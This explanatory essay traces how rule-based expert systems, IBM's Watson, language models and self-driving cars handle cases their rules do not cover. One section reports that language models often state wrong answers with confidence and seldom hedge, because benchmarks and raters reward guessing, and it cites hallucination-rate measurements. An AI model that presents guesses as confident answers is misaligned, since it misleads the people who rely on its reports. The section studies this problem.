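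He got most of those rules by showing experts what R1 had done wrong. An expert would spot a mistake, explain it, and usually mention several related points that had never come up before. For two parts of the job, the experts wrongly swore that they had already told him everything. In Collins's terms, much of this was relational knowledge, which people can state once something prompts them. The prompt was usually a mistake, so the builders could not collect the knowledge in advance.

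Even a complete set of rules would not have stayed complete, because Digital kept changing its products. R1 shrank to about 500 rules when McDermott's group rewrote it, but was back to 850 by December 1980. Polit gives a later figure of 2,500 and thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) puts the total at 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or about 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital designed a new programming language partly to make the rules manageable.

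Such systems could be useful despite their high maintenance costs. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes one at AT&T for telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as Digital's computers. Preparing a factory order by hand had generally taken 7 to 14 days, and the system could do it at the push of a button. Its builders still needed to talk to product experts, because nobody could work out all the rules from the equipment's physical design; some restrictions existed only because the marketing department wanted them.

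### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense. He thought expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed abruptly outside their specialties, because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people fall back on. A medical program might have hundreds of rules about bacteria but no rule that dead people stay dead. If someone wrote down this background knowledge once, later programs could share it. Lenat also hoped that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, so that people would not have to enter it by hand.

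Cyc's staff wrote statements in a formal language based on logic and sorted them into separate contexts, so that "there are no vampires" and "Dracula is a vampire" could both be true. After more than thirty years and well over a thousand person-years of work, Cyc held tens of millions of statements. It found some commercial and government uses, but it never clearly became able to learn by reading instead of having people write its rules. Language models have since learned to answer many everyday questions from ordinary text, without anyone translating it into logic. This makes Cyc look like a laborious way to give a machine common sense, although it doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

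### The Dreyfus account of skill

Hubert Dreyfus thought that expert systems had a deeper problem than cost. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill in five stages, with driving as one of their main examples.

1. A novice follows rules about things that anyone can identify, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses cues that come from experience, such as the sound of the engine.
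3. A competent driver chooses a goal and a plan, and uses them to decide which cues matter.
4. A proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, and then thinks about what to do.
5. An expert eases off the accelerator without having to think about it.

On this account, experts have mostly stopped using rules. When an interviewer presses them for rules, they give the ones they remember from training. The brothers therefore predicted that a program built from experts' rules could become competent but would not match the experts.

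Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, had already complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus would find one method that did not work and conclude that no method could. For example, Dreyfus assumed that a computer must search a long list one item at a time. He also asked whether computers could play chess, when it would have been more useful to ask how well they could play and how large they needed to be. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation had "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

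Papert was largely right about chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that people had largely designed by hand. But the later Dreyfus prediction was about rules taken from experts, and Deep Blue relied on an amount of search that no grandmaster could have described or performed. Another of Papert's objections still applies to the five stages, which describe how skill feels from the inside. He warned that such a description doesn't show how a machine must work to get the same result.

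MYCIN is evidence against the prediction as the Dreyfus brothers made it. They could discount R1 because configuring a computer means tracking hundreds of constraints, which may leave little room for intuition, but that argument is harder to make about treating meningitis. MYCIN's builders had supplemented the specialists' experience with published cases and hundreds of hospital records, but they still gave the program a set of explicit rules.

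The best defence of the Dreyfus view is that the Stanford doctors in the trial had only written summaries of the patients. A specialist at the bedside can notice that a patient looks worse than the laboratory results suggest, so the trial left out much of what the brothers meant by intuition. It shows that explicit rules can match specialists once somebody has recorded the patient's condition as a list of findings.

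A weaker version of the prediction, that such programs do badly in situations their authors did not foresee, has held up much better. In 1984 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out that MYCIN would treat cholera with two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration first. The advice was safe only if the person using it already knew, as a doctor would, to replace the lost fluids.

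R1 had similar trouble with the world outside the cabinet. Its early versions lined up all the equipment in a straight row, as if every customer's room were indefinitely long, so they could not work out the exact length of some cables. They also added any missing parts to an order, as McDermott intended, until a factory manager complained that this made the plans useless for assembly. The factory needed to build what it could while someone asked the customer about the missing parts. After people noticed these problems, McDermott and his colleagues added about 50 rules to fix how R1 handled missing parts and about 100 to fix the floor plans.

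## How do question-answering machines answer questions no rule covers?

MYCIN and R1 each handled one kind of problem, so their builders could at least try to list the situations that might come up. Nobody can list them all for general-knowledge questions. The simplest quiz machine would have one rule per type of question, such as searching a list of presidents when a clue is about a US president. Ferrucci and colleagues checked how far such rules could get by taking 20,000 random *Jeopardy!* clues and picking out the word in each that names the type of answer wanted, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess.

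The 20,000 clues had 2,500 different types. The 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues, and about 12 percent of clues named no type, only "it" or "this". The other 2,300 types covered more than 7,600 clues, or a little over three clues per type. An engineer who had written rules for the common types would therefore need a new rule for every few clues after that.

Knowing the type isn't enough to find the answer either. Watson could simply look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues, because people can phrase the same fact in so many ways.

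### One clue through DeepQA

DeepQA, a design by IBM's engineers, generates many possible answers, collects evidence about each, and chooses among them only at the end. One of the engineers' examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Richard Nixon.

1. Watson parses the clue and finds its focus, the part that the answer would replace. Here the focus is "He", which suggests a man but says little else.
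2. It runs several text searches and database queries. These cast a wide net, because Watson can't recover later if the right answer is missing. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues.
3. It extracts several hundred candidate answers from the results, including "Nixon" and "Ford".
4. Some quick tests cut the list to about 100.
5. Watson searches again for each survivor, this time with the candidate's name in the query. One passage it finds is "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 scoring programs then rate the evidence.
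6. It merges candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe" in another clue, and combines their scores.
7. A trained model turns each candidate's scores into a confidence, and the candidate with the highest confidence becomes Watson's answer.

Each scorer can easily go wrong. One counts the words shared by the clue and the passage, giving rare words more weight. Another checks for matching sequences of words, such as the date. Both score Ford about as highly as Nixon because the two names are in the same sentence. A scorer that compares grammatical structure does better, because the structure shows who pardoned whom.

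Other scorers check facts about time and place. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. The dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. When a clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, Bolivia had the higher simple search scores because the news had often covered a border dispute. Geographical evidence and better passages put Argentina ahead.

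Watson still contained many hand-written rules. People wrote the scorers, and the parser relied partly on grammar rules. Unlike in an expert system, no single rule could decide the answer, so a rule could be wrong fairly often and still be useful.

### From scores to confidence

Somebody or something has to decide how much each scorer counts. In MYCIN, specialists chose the certainty factors. Watson's engineers instead ran the system on thousands of old clues with known answers and fitted the weights to the results. The full model had several layers and used different weights for different classes of question, but its basic form was logistic regression. With three scorers, the confidence in a candidate is

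$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3)}}$$

where each *x* is a score, each *w* is a learned weight, and *w*₀ sets the starting level before any evidence comes in. The formula turns any weighted total into a number between 0 and 1.

As an invented example, suppose *w*₀ is −4 and the weights are 1.5 for shared words, 1 for matching runs of words and 4 for grammatical structure.

| Candidate | Shared words | Matching runs | Structure | Weighted total | Confidence |
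|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| Ford | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.45 | 0.19 |

The confidences add up to slightly more than 1 because the formula treats each candidate separately. Without the structure scorer, Nixon and Ford would tie.

A common way to learn the weights is to start with arbitrary values and correct them after each example. The correction to weight *i* is

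$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y - p)\,x_i$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and η is a small number that controls the size of the step. In the example, Nixon's confidence was 0.15 too low and Ford's was 0.19 too high. Adding the corrections for both candidates raises the structure weight by about 0.11η and lowers the weight for shared words by about 0.04η. After many clues, the weights reflect how well each scorer has separated right answers from wrong ones. Nobody has to know in advance how much grammar should count against word overlap, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

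The method relies on old clues being a good guide to new ones. It also needs many questions with agreed answers, which *Jeopardy!* had built up over more than 25 years on television.

### When to buzz

A *Jeopardy!* contestant who buzzes in first gains the value of the clue for a right answer and loses the same amount for a wrong one. If the clue is worth *D* dollars and the contestant is right with probability *p*, the expected gain is

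$$pD - (1-p)D = (2p-1)D$$

This is positive whenever *p* is above one half. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) reports that Watson's default threshold was close to 50 percent. At exactly 50 percent, buzzing was slightly better than silence because it kept the clue from the opponents. But Watson was a little overconfident around that level, and its wrong answers often revealed the right one to the other players.

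Near the end of a game, the threshold could change a lot. Suppose Watson has $20,000, its closest rival has $7,500, and the last clue before the final round is worth $2,000. Players can at most double their money in the final round. If Watson stays silent, the rival can reach $9,500 and then $19,000, so Watson can't lose as long as it bets sensibly. If Watson answers wrongly, it drops to $18,000 and the rival can overtake it. In such cases the engineers prohibited Watson from buzzing, however confident it was.

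A confidence threshold is useful only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that would each get 40 percent of the questions right if they attempted them all. The first is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so if it attempts only the half of the questions where it is most confident, it gets 80 percent of them right. The second system's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, so it gets 40 percent right however few it attempts.

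IBM's earlier system, PIQUANT, was close to this second kind of machine. Four people had spent six years developing it, but it was still not competitive at *Jeopardy!* after another month of work to adapt it.

| Player | Share of clues attempted or answered | Share of those right |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
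| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical human winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, 2004 winning streak | 62% | 92% |

The human figures are not quite comparable with the machines', because people could answer only when they beat two opponents to the buzzer, and the machines had no such competition in these tests. Watson's 70 percent therefore doesn't mean that it knew more than Jennings. In practice games against former contestants, the 2010 version won 64 percent of the time. It had also become fast enough to play, because running it on about 2,500 processor cores in parallel cut the time for one clue from two hours on a single processor to between three and five seconds.

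### The match and the Toronto error

Watson beat Jennings and Brad Rutter in a contest that ended on 14 January 2011 and aired a month later. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, wrote that a computer had been better than the human experts at answering a broad range of questions. But as a test of question-answering ability, the contest favored Watson, because IBM and the producers had left out clues with pictures or sound and clues that needed spoken instructions from the host. Watson also received each clue as text and could press the buzzer with very consistent timing.

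Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. Its confidence was only about 14 percent, with Chicago close behind at 11 percent, and it bet just $947. On an ordinary clue, the confidence threshold would have kept Watson from buzzing, but this clue came in the final round, where every contestant has to answer.

The clue began with "Its largest airport", so only the category title, "U.S. Cities", gave the type of answer. Watson had learned to treat category titles as weak evidence, which is usually right because some are puns, such as "tutu much" for clues about ballet, and others are only loosely connected to the answers. A programmer could have added a rule that answers in a category called "U.S. Cities" must be US cities, but Watson would then have needed a way to recognise the categories where such a rule fails.

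### Watson in oncology

IBM soon tried to use Watson in cancer care. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train a product called Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for individual patients. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a separate system. A University of Texas audit published in 2017 found that MD Anderson had spent about $62 million on the project without putting the system into clinical use. In 2018 the health news site STAT described internal IBM documents that listed "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson for Oncology. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

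Doctors at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, compared Watson's advice with the decisions of their own specialists in 638 cases of breast cancer. The two agreed in 93 percent of cases, counting treatments that Watson listed only "for consideration". But agreement doesn't show that the advice helped anybody, and specialists would have little reason to consult a system that always agreed with them.

An earlier experiment suggests why the move was difficult. When Ferrucci and colleagues gave DeepQA questions from a government-sponsored competition, it got about 35 percent right, though it was already getting more than half of *Jeopardy!* clues right. Accuracy rose above 60 percent after they added components built for the new questions and retrained the final weighting on examples with known answers. The general design carried over to the new task, but the engineers had to retrain the weights,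 which required new questions with reliable answers.

Oncology has few questions of this kind. According to STAT, Sloan Kettering's doctors trained the product on small numbers of hypothetical patients, and the "right" answers were the treatments that a few specialists preferred. Other good doctors may disagree, as MYCIN's evaluators did when they split evenly over penicillin. Hospitals in other countries may also have different drugs or guidelines. Even the outcome of a real case can't fully settle which treatment was best, because nobody finds out how the same patient would have done on another one.

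The other, more ordinary obstacles were that clinical notes contain abbreviations and gaps that encyclopedias don't, and that MD Anderson changed its electronic records software during the project. The audit did not cover whether the system worked scientifically, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the technology rather than management. But a shortage of agreed answers would have caused problems even in a well-run project, because Watson's confidence scores depended on them.

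### Learning to answer by predicting text

Large language models don't need a separate program for each step that Watson took, such as finding the type of answer or comparing dates. During training, the model's parameters are adjusted on an enormous amount of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave it. If the text is "Ford pardoned Nixon" and the model gives "Nixon" a probability of 0.01 after the first two words, the penalty is 4.6. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.7.

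The objective includes nothing about questions or truth, but a model can't predict such sentences well unless its parameters somehow store a good deal about presidents and pardons, along with the grammar that shows who pardoned whom. Developers then refine the model with feedback, for instance from people who compare two answers and choose the better one. This makes the model much more likely to answer a question than to continue with a list of similar questions, which would also be plausible text.

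The change makes it harder to see why a machine gave a particular answer. Watson's engineers could look at the scores for Argentina and Bolivia and see which kinds of evidence had put one ahead of the other. A language model that answers from its parameters has no comparable list of passages, although many current products also search the web and cite what they find.

The model also does not automatically come with a confidence like Watson's. The probability of a token is a prediction about text, and it can be low for a right answer simply because the answer can be phrased in several ways. "Nixon", "Richard Nixon" and "the 37th president" split the probability between them, whereas Watson would merge them before ranking its candidates.

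### Expert-level scores and their baselines

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer with a web search. On the larger collection it was drawn from, people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 percent right. Skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. In 2024 OpenAI hired experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored about 70 percent. By late 2025, OpenAI and Google were reporting scores above 90 percent for their models.

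This performance is expert-level compared with those scientists on those questions. The benchmark is now too easy to distinguish the best models from each other, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis lists it among its older tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to create a harder test. Experts submitted questions in more than 100 subjects, and the organisers automatically rejected any that the leading models of the time could answer. About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempted submissions remained, and reviewers reduced these to 2,500. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives the best score at the launch in January 2025 as 8.3 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had the best score by 12 February 2026, at 48.4 percent. Human experts score around 90 percent in their own fields.

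The February score was therefore well below expert level. The starting scores were low partly because the organisers had removed questions that the models could already answer. The human figure also combines the results of many people, each working in a familiar subject. No individual could expect to get 90 percent on the whole exam, and a model that scores 48 percent may already answer more questions correctly than any one person could.

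Models have improved since February, and Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, in its main index. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on this set and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. This ranking doesn't show how either model compares with human experts. According to *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, from Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the original exam, a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with known answers, but wouldn't by itself show that a model could do research.

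Models that score well on hard questions aren't necessarily as reliable on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed on all four tries on a family of related prompts.

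This drop is less serious than it sounds, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. The actual mistakes, however, were concentrated in certain tasks. Kelly and colleagues report that 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped models much less than it did with text and symbols. A user could therefore catch many of the errors by checking a model's description of a picture against the picture itself, but would miss the quarter or so that came from other tasks.

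### Why language models guess

Watson did not answer when its confidence was low, because a wrong answer cost money. Most tests of language models have no such penalty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among the prominent benchmarks that mark every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

The effect on a sensible test-taker is easy to calculate. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost *c* points, and "I don't know" earn nothing. Answering pays on average when

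$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

In *Jeopardy!*, the penalty *c* is 1, so the threshold is 50 percent. A penalty of 3 points would raise it to 75 percent. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and a model should always guess.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of the 100 four-option questions in a test and can only guess at the other 40. If it guesses, it gets about 10 more right and scores about 70, whereas it scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to those questions. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the 30 or so wrong guesses would reduce the score from about 70 to about 40, so guessing would score lower than answering "I don't know".

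Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state falsehoods with confidence in large part because the usual scoring rewards guessing. Some errors come from the first stage of training, because a model can't always distinguish a true statement from an equally plausible false one. For example, the usual pattern of birthdays doesn't reveal a particular stranger's birthday. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but developers want high scores, and guessing raises them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change how the main benchmarks award points, and that extra tests for hallucination won't be enough.

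The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the benchmarks cause. Human feedback can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also points out that people who rate answers often prefer a confident, fluent one to one that expresses doubt. Developers can penalise wrong answers in their own training without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

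Some tests now penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis runs a test of 3,000 factual questions called AA-Omniscience. One version of its score works like *Jeopardy!*, adding a point for each right answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and leaving the score unchanged for an abstention. The scale runs from −100 to +100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Google's model led in early November 2026 with 54. A model could get this score with, say, 70 percent right, 16 percent wrong and 14 percent unanswered.

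Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it doesn't get right. The rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher factual accuracy, so knowing a lot evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing when it doesn't know. The hallucination rate counts for only 5 percent of the company's main index. Factual accuracy and HLE-Diamond count for 10 percent each, and both give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

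Users can't make up for this by looking for doubt in the wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in only 24.7 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedging was a weak sign of error, since 64 percent of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40 percent of the rest. These figures cover only doubts that models expressed without being asked, so developers might still be able to extract a better measure of confidence from the same models.

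Some of the questions in that experiment did not specify whom or what they were about, so several answers could fit the wording. The models sometimes asked for clarification. When they answered instead, they were wrong 52 percent of the time, and only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

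## How do self-driving cars act when traffic rules are vague or conflict?

A language model can decline to answer an ambiguous question, but a car in moving traffic has no equivalent option, because even stopping is an action, and on a freeway it may be the most dangerous one.

Traffic law leaves many driving decisions open, partly because some of its terms are vague. California's Vehicle Code, for example, forbids drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", without giving a distance. Rules can also conflict, as when a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid line. And drivers rely on customs that no statute mentions. According to a 2015 *New York Times* report, a Google test car got stuck at a four-way stop in 2009 because its software waited for the other cars to stop completely, but they kept creeping forward. Google's engineers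 programmed their cars to edge forward too, so that other drivers could see the cars were about to go.

Google's car was Millar and Kerr's second example of a machine whose rules do not fully determine its success. The project has since become Waymo, a robotaxi company with about 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so there is now much more evidence about how such cars work.

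### A formula for a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, tried to replace vague terms such as "safe distance" with calculations in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and leaves room for other people's reasonable mistakes. The car could still be in a crash, since a car with traffic on every side can't stop somebody from driving into it.

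For a car following another, RSS works out the gap from a bad case:

1. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate *b*<sub>f</sub>.
2. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and meanwhile it accelerates at a rate *a*.
3. The rear car then brakes at *b*<sub>r</sub>, the weakest braking that its designers think it might have.

If the cars start at speeds *v*<sub>f</sub> and *v*<sub>r</sub>, the required gap is

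$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it travels 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second before it starts braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe following distance then depends on how hard the rear car brakes.

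| Rear car's braking | Its braking distance | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 24 m |
| 4 m/s² | 58 m | 43 m |
| 2 m/s² | 116 m | 101 m |

For comparison, the familiar advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front gives 40 metres at this speed.

The formula is exact, but somebody has to choose the values that go into it. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many things that can weaken a car's brakes, including wear, overheating, puddles and cold tyres. The car in front may also stop faster than expected because its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. If designers assume the worst about everything, the car will leave gaps so long that other drivers will probably keep moving into them, and few people will want to use the car. If designers assume milder conditions, the guarantee fails whenever that assumption is wrong. Shalev-Shwartz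 and colleagues left the values for companies to discuss with regulators.

RSS therefore still depends on a judgement about what is "reasonable and prudent", but the judgement comes at a better time. Engineers and regulators can argue about a braking rate before anyone builds the car, whereas a court usually has to decide what was reasonable after a crash.

Koopman and colleagues suggest using different numbers in different conditions. They would divide a car's operational design domain (the places, roads and conditions in which it is meant to drive) into small parts, such as dry, flat road and icy hills, and prove the car safe in each. The remaining uncertainty would be whether the car has correctly identified which part it is in.

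Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens while the two cars are still moving, because it compares only the places where they come to rest. Suppose that in the example above the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4. The formula gives a required gap of zero. But the rear car speeds up during its half-second reaction time, so it gains about 2.4 metres on the front car before its stronger braking evens out their speeds. If the cars had started one metre apart, they would have collided. They added a calculation for such cases.

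*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) also gives each RSS rule a "proper response" for when the gap gets too short, such as braking at a certain rate. If the car begins the response while the rule's safety condition still holds, and the assumptions about brakes and reaction times are correct, it provably won't hit the car in front. The response may be quite uncomfortable for passengers, so engineers don't want a car to drive that way all the time. In the design described by *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the main planner drives normally while a monitor checks the safety condition. When the condition fails, the monitor hands control to a simple program that carries out the proper response, and it returns control to the planner once there is a comfortable margin. The proof doesn't depend on how the main planner works, so this design is attractive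 when the planner is a large learned model.

### Ranking the rules

Some conflicts between traffic rules are easy to settle. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety*, for example, ranks avoiding a crash above obeying the rules about lane lines. When an object suddenly appears in front of the car, the car should swerve into the next lane if it can do so without causing another collision.

Early self-driving cars handled routine conflicts with hand-written modes. Stanford University's Junior came second in a 2007 driverless-car race that the US military research agency DARPA held in mock city traffic. Its planner had 13 modes, including modes for waiting at stop signs, crossing the centre line to get around an obstacle, and holding back when another car went out of turn. Engineers can easily inspect such a planner, but they have to think of every mode and decide exactly when the car should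 enter it.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a more general method, which was used on cars at nuTonomy, part of the car-technology company Aptiv. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates it, for instance by counting the metres the car drives over a solid line. Engineers then rank the rules. If the rules are all in a single order, the software compares two outcomes on the highest rule and uses lower ones only to break ties. Engineers can also leave two rules unranked against each other, in which case there may be no single best outcome and the planner is free to choose.

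Many planners use a cost function instead. The software generates many possible paths, adds up the penalties for each, and picks the path with the lowest total. In an invented example, a van blocks the lane on a road with a solid centre line, the opposite lane is clear, and the van's driver will be back in two minutes. The penalties are 2 points for each metre over the line and half a point for each second of delay.

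| Option | Metres over the line | Seconds of delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| Pass the van | 15 | 5 | 32.5 |

The cost function makes the car pass, but it would have made the car wait if the delay had been shorter than 65 seconds. A rulebook that ranks staying off the line above avoiding delay would make the car wait indefinitely, while the reverse ranking would make it cross the line to save a single second. Engineers can fix this by adding a rule against delays longer than a minute and ranking it above the line rule, but they have to anticipate the need for it.

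Cost functions are more flexible than strict rankings, but they can let a long enough delay outweigh a small risk of hitting a pedestrian. Strict ranking prevents this, so it makes sense to rank avoiding collisions above everything else and weigh the remaining goals against each other. Traffic law doesn't specify the weights or most of the ranking.

The number of possible paths is also a problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a driving instructor tells a pupil to overtake the car on the left, rather than to drive 13.7 metres and then accelerate at 0.8 m/s². Their planner chose among manoeuvres described in the instructor's terms, which kept the number of paths it had to examine at any moment below 10,000. Instructions that leave out most of the details can therefore help a computer as well as a pupil.

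### Customs and odd cases

Police sometimes slow freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, driving side by side across all the lanes. Most drivers who come up behind one realise that they shouldn't pass, though their driving instructors probably never mentioned it. In November 2026 a Waymo car tried to overtake one and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. According to Rivers, three other Waymo cars had driven into an active construction zone the day before.

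California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo soon stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. It then issued a recall, which for automated vehicles usually means a change to the software. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. While it is still working on a permanent fix, Waymo has narrowed the operational design domain by keeping its cars off freeways. Narrowing the domain reliably avoids situations that a car handles badly, as long as a map can show where they will occur.

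No map can show where a police officer will start directing traffic. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow instructions. Waymo issued two recalls at the same time, one of them to improve how its cars do this. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a car followed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A rule that officers outrank traffic lights doesn't cover this case unless it also specifies what to do when the car can no longer see the officer. Human drivers would normally assume that the officer was still there.

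Critics have long argued that patching such cases one by one will never end. The blogger egdaylight, drawing on Dreyfus and Wittgenstein, mocks the idea that engineers can keep adding a rule for each "corner case". In the blogger's example, a person drives around a big rock but not around a crumpled newspaper, while a self-driving car tries to avoid both. A rule about newspapers would not cover plastic bags, leaves or cardboard boxes, and the rules would also have to separate full boxes from empty ones. The worry is reasonable, because R1's rules multiplied even though it only had to configure computers.

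One reader replied that engineers don't need to write a rule for each case, because much of the software learns from examples. The reader said they can add pictures of newspapers to the training data, and the model needs to grow only a little, if at all. egdaylight answered that odd cases remain a problem for learned systems too.

Learning from examples spares engineers an endless list of rules, but how a learned system handles a new case depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to generalize from those examples. The recalls of November 2026 show that new cases were still turning up after years of driving on public roads. They don't show that driverless cars are impossible, since human drivers also meet situations that nobody prepared them for. A car can be safe enough if the cases it handles badly are rare or mostly harmless.

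### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, developers record good drivers and train a model to copy them instead of writing down how to drive. The model receives a description of the scene at each moment, and training adjusts its parameters until its steering and speed are close to the driver's. Developers don't have to define a reasonable gap because the recordings contain thousands of examples.

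Copying human drivers has a serious weakness because a model's mistakes change the situations it faces next. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. If the model makes a small error and starts to drift, it has few examples to copy and is more likely to make another error, which takes it even further from the situations in the recordings.

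A simple calculation shows how quickly this can get worse. Suppose the model has a probability ε of making its first mistake at each step and never recovers from one. A mistake near the start of a drive spoils almost all of the steps and a mistake near the end spoils only a few, so the expected number of bad steps in a drive of *T* steps is roughly

$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one, it will average about 5 bad steps in a 100-step drive. A model that recovered immediately would average ε*T*, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the first figure and doubles the second. Real models usually recover from some of their mistakes, so the first figure is close to the worst case.

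Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy in 2011, known as DAgger:

1. Train a model on recordings of an expert.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train the model again, and repeat.

The model then has examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. On public roads, however, the second step means letting a model that drives badly control a car, so developers often use simulators or create the mistakes artificially. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University created them artificially for ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. He altered the camera images to look as if the van had drifted and paired them with the steering that would bring it back.

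Waymo's researchers used a similar method in *ChauffeurNet* (2018), after finding that plain imitation failed in complex situations even with 30 million examples. They moved the car's recorded position by up to half a metre and trained the model to return smoothly to its path. Some of the altered examples led to collisions, so they also added penalties for hitting things and leaving the road. The model could also predict the driver's next action from the car's recent motion. For example, it could learn that a slowing car will probably keep slowing, without learning anything about stop signs. The researchers therefore hid the recent motion in half of the examples.

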